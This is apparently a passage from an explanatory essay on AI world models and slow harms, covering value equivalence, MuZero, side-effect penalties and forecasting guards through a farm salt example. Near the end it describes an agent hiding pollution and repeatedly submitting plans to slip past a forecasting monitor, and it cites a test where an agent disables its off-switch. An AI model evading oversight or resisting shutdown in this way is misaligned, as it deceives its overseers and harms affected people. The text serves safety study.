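| Robot's light sensor | 8 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1,500 |
| Filter pressure at the plant | 1,000 seconds | 23 days | about 2,000 |
| Monthly rise in the field's salt | 30 days | 300 days | 10 |
| Filter damage at the plant | 3 months | 2 years | 8 |
| Change in listening on Pandora | over a year | 21 months | 1 |

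Researchers have tested jumpy and hierarchical world models, including HWM in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, on problems like the one in the top row, which provide many examples of each step. But a plant or a field provides very few month-long examples. Farebrother and colleagues note that training also becomes noisier and less stable as the horizon grows.

Pandora's record covers only one full period, but almost 35 million listeners went through it at the same time. Similarly, a farmer who uses a hundred plots still has to wait a full season to learn the season's effect, but doesn't have to wait a hundred seasons. Observing many copies at once isn't possible when only one exists, as with a town's water plant.

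Having many copies of a system also doesn't mean that many actions can be tested. The experiment on Pandora's listeners gave precise estimates for nine levels of advertising, but little information about other kinds of change, such as making each advertisement longer. A planner may compare thousands of plans in a single search, which is more than any set of long experiments could cover.

A model can get around this if different actions cause slow damage through the same measured quantity. It can forecast the effect of a watering schedule that nobody has tried for a whole season by combining short experiments on how much salt each schedule adds with long records of crops in very salty soil, whichever schedule made it salty. The forecast will still be wrong if the new schedule also does harm that neither dataset records, such as slowly compacting the soil.

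## Whether an agent's model keeps harms that its reward ignores

Even when the data record a slow harm, training can remove it from the model, because the training objective determines what the model leaves out. Suppose the farmer switches to a crop that tolerates salt. The crop never fails, and heavy watering always makes it grow 5.2% faster than light watering, but the salt now seeps into a neighbour's well. If the agent's reward is only the day's growth, distinguishing a healthy field from a salted one does not improve the predictions of a model trained to predict reward.

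### Models that predict only what planning needs

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when such a model is good enough. To evaluate a policy π, a planner repeatedly applies a Bellman operator, which turns a function v of the state into a new one:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\,v(s')\right]$$

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and function in the set. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will do equally well with either model, so it can use the simpler one.

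The argument for this principle is that a small model trained to match every transition wastes capacity on details that affect no decision. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model with the best overall fit can get the planner's values wrong even when another model of the same size would get them exactly right. They also trained both kinds of model on the same randomly collected data, on tasks such as crossing four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had to be small.

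Suppose two fields have the same weather, moisture and plants, but one has no salt and the other has 25 units. If the crop is salt-tolerant, a given watering schedule produces the same growth on both. A model that represents the two fields as a single state is therefore value equivalent for every policy and every value function based on growth. Even the strictest kind of state abstraction allows them to be merged, although the difference in salt matters to the neighbour.

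Discounting can hide the difference even when the reward depends on salt. If the original crop grows 1 unit a day until it dies, constant heavy watering at a discount factor of 0.95 has a value of 20.00 on a fresh field and 19.99 on a field halfway to failure. A network's ordinary error can easily be larger than that gap.

Designers can make the model keep track of salt by adding salt level to the functions it must predict correctly. A model that treats the two fields as the same would then give a wrong answer and no longer qualify. Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies or functions never allows more models to qualify. If a model must be correct for every policy and for as many independent functions as there are states, only the true model qualifies. But someone has to think of salt, or else add so many functions that the model is no longer simple.

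### MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known system of this kind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three parts. One network turns past observations into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts the value of a hidden state and the moves that a search would choose from it. Training runs the model five actions ahead and compares its predicted rewards, values and moves with targets from real play and search. Training does not require the hidden state to match the board or contain enough information to redraw it.

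MuZero was not given the rules of Go, chess or shogi, but it played them as well as AlphaZero, an earlier system that had the rules. It also set a record on a collection of 57 Atari games. In Go, MuZero's model worked as well as a perfect one in searches of up to 10 seconds, although its training searches took only about a tenth of a second.

The games MuZero plays suit its method because only the score matters. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model generalises poorly to policies it did not see in training. MuZero can still plan with the model because its policy network steers the search towards actions the model predicts more accurately. Someone who used the model to check an unusual plan would lose that protection, and the model was trained to predict only reward, value and moves.

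### Models trained without reward

Training a model to predict observations or latent states creates no task-specific pressure to drop information about the salt. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a compact latent model of the same name without reward and recovered physical quantities from its latent states. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), latent states shaped by reward may lack information that a new task needs, while those trained to reconstruct images may keep irrelevant detail.

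A model can still fail to learn a variable that barely affects the image. Suppose a salt crust brightens 1% of the pixels by 10 levels, while moving leaves change half the pixels by 20 levels. The crust contributes 1 to the average squared error (0.01 × 10²), and the leaves contribute 200 (0.5 × 20²). A small model trained on pixels would reduce its loss far more by modelling the leaves.

Latent prediction lets the model ignore the leaves, but the model may also lose the crust. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues that the usual safeguards against collapse protect only overall statistics, such as how widely the latent states vary. A model can preserve those statistics and still lose information about causes and effects. If the salt never shows in any observation, removing reward from the training objective won't help the model detect it.

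### Penalising lost options

Designers could add a penalty for polluting a well, but only if they foresaw the pollution. Several proposals try to avoid relying on this foresight by penalising an agent for reducing what it, or anyone after it, could do later. These penalties require predictions about effects that the original reward doesn't cover.

Relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, predicts which states the agent can still reach. It compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

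$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x}\max\left(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\right)$$

R(s; x) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the quickest policy takes to get from s to x. Distant states count less when γ = 0.99, while setting γ = 1 makes the horizon unlimited, so that only permanent losses count. The agent's reward falls by β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

In one test on a grid, a box blocked the agent's way. The agent could take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it would stay stuck, or a slightly longer route by pushing it aside. Neither push was fully reversible, so a penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state was the same for both, and the agent took the shortest route. Relative reachability penalized the push into the corner more because it made many more states unreachable, so the agent took the longer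 route. However, the method needed a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, as well as the reachability of every state from every other, which is impractical beyond small grids.

In the field example, this penalty would cover salt even if nobody had named it as a harm. Suppose the model records salt from 0 to 30 units in steps of 0.1, with γ = 1. A day of heavy watering makes one of the 301 levels permanently unreachable, so the penalty is β/301 compared with doing nothing that day. The extra growth is worth 0.052 units, so the agent will still water heavily unless β is above about 15.7. If the model has merged all the salt levels, the penalty is zero for any β.

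Attainable utility preservation (AUP) predicts changes in the agent's ability to earn other rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, used 30 randomly generated reward functions with a discount factor of 0.996. For each one, they penalised any difference between the value after the agent's action and the value after doing nothing. To catch delayed effects, most versions used a perfect model to simulate the agent doing nothing afterwards, up to step 9.

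In one test, a switch turned the agent off unless the agent disabled it within two steps. Suppose one of the other rewards is 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now changes the value the agent can get from that reward by only 1, because the agent could still disable it a step later. If the agent is instead simulated doing nothing afterward, it stays on if it disabled the switch and is turned off if it didn't, and the difference is 250. The full version of AUP passed all five tests, while the version without a model failed this one. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that comparing the two futures at a single later step misses effects that appear after it.

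*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with changing patterns of cells, using a single extra reward learned from random exploration. On one task, AUP earned 111% of a standard agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. On another, it removed only about a quarter of the side effects, and when the penalty was much stronger, the agent stopped moving.

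*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to complete possible later tasks, each of which is to reach some state. In a deterministic world, the reward for a task is γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach that state from the agent's current state or from the baseline state, whichever is larger. The agent therefore gets no extra reward for preserving an option that would have disappeared anyway.

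In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, an ordinary agent caused two side effects per episode. Exact future-task rewards reduced this to zero, and a learned approximation reduced it to 0.53. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. The approximation used a discount factor of 0.95, so a task 100 steps away counts 0.6% as much as an immediate one.

The choice of baseline is a particular problem for slow harms. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open a door to leave a house, letting in wind that will break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the baseline is reset at every step, the agent is penalized for opening the door, but the broken vase then becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Likewise, an agent with this baseline would gain nothing by draining away salt that is already moving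 towards the well. Krakovna and colleagues recommend a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start. In the 2018 tests, however, that baseline sometimes made an agent rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

There is still little evidence from learned world models. In *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), a planner simulates each action with a learned model and rejects it if the predicted indirect effects break a safety rule. An earlier version of the paper reported 36 times fewer violations than with a standard network. The new version withdraws that result because the model had learned no causal links and the test had mainly measured extrapolation.

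### Representing, consulting and weighing the harm

An agent will reliably avoid polluting the well with salt only if its model represents the salt, its planner uses the model's forecast, and its objective gives the pollution enough weight.

Language-model agents often don't consult forecasts. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents a world model as an optional tool, and many tended not to use it even when it would have improved their foresight. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks whose hazards they had to piece together from the screen. Open-weight and flagship models carried out the harm in 71% to 92% of these tasks without extended reasoning, and in 18% to 52% with it. When the user's instruction included a sentence describing the hazard, the rate for general models fell to between 1% and 22%, so those models evidently had the relevant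 knowledge but hadn't applied it.

The added sentence helps show why an agent causes harm. If the agent behaves well once it has an accurate forecast, its problem was in making or consulting one. Two specialised computer-use agents still did the harm in 72% and 51% of tasks, so a better forecast alone would not have fixed them. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) similarly distinguishes between capturing a risk, bringing the prediction into the decision and acting on that prediction.

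An agent that forecasts the pollution and consults the forecast will still water heavily if its reward counts only growth. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, argues that training and evaluation give too little weight to harms that don't show up in a single conversation, such as gradual over-reliance.

A harm can influence an agent's policy without being part of the task reward. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) adds an output to a robot's world model that predicts whether a human operator will intervene at the next step. Operators usually step in before a failure, so the prediction gives an early warning. It influences the policy directly but is not added to the reward, so that the operators' habits don't distort the robot's value estimates. However, the prediction covers only the next step, and an operator won't intervene to stop a slow harm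 they can't see.

### A separate long-range forecaster

Designers could keep the agent's planning horizon short and use a separate model for long-range forecasts. The farm's agent would plan ten days ahead, and a forecaster trained on years of soil and well records would check its plans. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval already relies on an overseer's foresight, and a forecaster could supply some of it. Developers could train the forecaster on quantities the agent's reward ignores and test it separately, and people could read its predictions.

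Several recent guards for language-model agents have this structure, though over much shorter periods than a season. *JANUS* (2026) trains a guard on long simulated tasks to connect early signs with later harm, and reports better protection on four benchmarks without reducing ordinary performance. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model to predict the consequences of a computer agent's actions. It worked well with strong models, but open-weight models without further training often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk. Making such predictions for every action can take a lot of computation, so *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a small recurrent network to keep a running summary of risk.

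Predicting further ahead can also make an agent better at carrying out harmful plans. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned a world model, and that longer goals or better performance require a more accurate model. A forecaster that predicts when salt will reach the well could also help an agent keep the pollution hidden until the farm's lease ends. If the agent can freely use the forecaster to search for plans, the two together are again a long-range planner.

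Letting only an overseer use the forecaster, and telling the agent only whether a plan passed, is safer. But an agent that can keep submitting plans will find the forecaster's mistakes. Suppose the 100 plans that promise the most growth all pollute the well with salt, and the forecaster independently misses the pollution in 5% of them. An agent that submits them one after another has a 99.4% chance of getting one approved. If it may submit only three before a person takes over, the chance falls to 14%. If the forecaster doesn't track salt at all, the first plan will pass.
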